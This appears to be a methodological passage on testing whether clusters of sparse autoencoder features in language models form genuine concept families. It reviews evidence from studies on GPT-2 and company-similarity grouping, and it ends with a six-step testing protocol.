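When the researchers added adjectives to a noun, as in "yellow shovel", typically 20–60% of the noun's original features switched off, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. One would expect the features for "shovel" to stay active and those for "yellow" to join them. In the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer. On the noun itself, most of these had fallen close to zero rather than becoming strongly negative. Absorption is unlikely to be the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce it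 showed similar losses.

Families based on co-activation may depend on how the sampled text is worded. A good test would recount co-activations on differently phrased text. It would also check whether at least one member of the family fires, since this may be more stable than the activity of a particular member. If three members were active and each independently had a 40% chance of switching off, all three would switch off only about 6% of the time.

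### Evidence that the clustering did not use

Huang and Hahn tested their subspaces against parts of GPT-2 that earlier research had explained. For example, some prompts required the model to track the previous token. They replaced the contents of one subspace with those from a prompt where that token was different, and measured the effect on the model's answer. If a subspace represents the previous token, replacing it should have a large effect and replacing the others should have little.

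The researchers measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 when one has nearly all the effect. They considered scores above 0.6 satisfactory. Averaged over five tests, clusters of SAE features scored 0.56, compared with 0.21–0.38 for simple baselines such as random directions. Their own method, which learns subspaces directly from activations, scored 0.71.

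The SAE clusters seem to contain real information about how the model works, because the clustering did not use the model's answers. But the score of 0.56 was the best of 13 spectral configurations, and the worst scored 0.31, within the range of the baselines. The configuration in the main comparison divided the whole dictionary into only ten clusters, so the result is better evidence for broad regions of related features than for small concept families.

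In *Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders*, Molinari, Shao and colleagues (2024) tested spanning trees of companies against an outside measure. They ran descriptions from 27,888 annual reports through Llama 3.1 8B and added up the activations of each SAE feature. They then reduced the totals to 4,000 dimensions, built a minimum spanning tree of the companies for each year, and cut its longest links. The merging rule described in a footnote fits complete linkage, but cutting a minimum spanning tree this way gives single-linkage groups.

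The researchers then checked whether companies in the same group had similar changes in share price:

| Grouping | Average correlation of monthly returns |
|---|---|
| Spanning tree of SAE representations | 0.359 |
| Official industry codes | 0.231 |
| Best text embeddings | 0.219 |
| All companies together | 0.161 |

The original method chose the cut partly by maximising this correlation. A stricter version chose each year's cut from the previous five years and still scored about 0.39, although it covered a slightly different period. The advantage therefore doesn't come only from fitting the cut to the results.

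The study clustered companies, not features, so it doesn't show that SAE features form families. It also can't show that the spanning tree caused the improvement, because the researchers grouped the text embeddings with spectral clustering instead of a tree. For future work, they suggested replacing the tree with k-means.

The score may also hide chaining because it gives every cluster equal weight. Suppose 200 companies form 100 pairs with a correlation of 0.50, and the other 800 form one chained group with a correlation of 0.16. The average over clusters is almost 0.50, but the average weighted by company is 0.23. Outside evidence is most useful when chaining artifacts would lower the score.

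Human categories are another possible standard, but a family could be real in the model without matching a category that people would choose. Bolik and colleagues grouped words by the overlap between their active SAE features and compared the groups with human categories such as birds. The best match was no better than one based on the model's ordinary activations. The feature overlaps also followed the model's own similarities more closely than they followed human judgments.

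Readable labels are weaker evidence than any of these tests. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, but language-model explanations could still score highly at predicting when features fired. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its explanation scored 0.87, but its match in a second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

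Labels still contain some information. In ordinary GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features had better explanations, with 4.5 times as many perfect scores as unstable ones. Group labels need more caution, because a language model can usually find something that ten features have in common. If the labels come from the same texts used to measure the co-activations, they aren't independent evidence.

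A blind test would make labels more useful. The researcher could take five members of a family, add one feature from a nearby group, and ask a person or language model to pick the outsider from the texts that activate each feature. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. To keep the test from being too easy, the researcher could choose an outsider that activates about as often as the family members and has a fairly similar direction.

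### A protocol for testing a family

The tests below start with those that need no new training. Researchers should choose the measures and passing scores before they look at the groups.

1. State whether the proposed family is a compact group, a continuous range or a parent with children. If its members don't have the similarities, order or direction that this structure requires, the proposal fails. A high cophenetic correlation for the whole tree doesn't count in its favour.
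2. Run the same clustering on at least 100 artificial datasets. Use shuffled activations for co-activation and covariance-matched directions for decoder similarity. If more than five of the 100 datasets contain a group at least as large and tight, chance is a sufficient explanation.
3. Change the threshold, the linkage rule and the type of clustering. A compact family fails if average linkage and Leiden scatter its members. A range can survive being split by complete linkage, but it fails if it depends on one narrow threshold or an isolated bridging feature.
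4. Train at least two more SAEs from different seeds and repeat the clustering. The result counts against the family if no group in the new SAEs covers similar inputs better than random groups with the same size and firing frequencies.
5. Test the family on new text and on a property that the clustering did not use, preferably its effect on the model's answers. The family fails as an explanation of the model's behaviour if changing it has no more effect than changing a matched random group.
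6. Give the family a name only after these tests, and check the name with the blind outsider test. If people or language models can't identify outsiders more often than chance, the name should be dropped, even if the group itself has passed the earlier steps.
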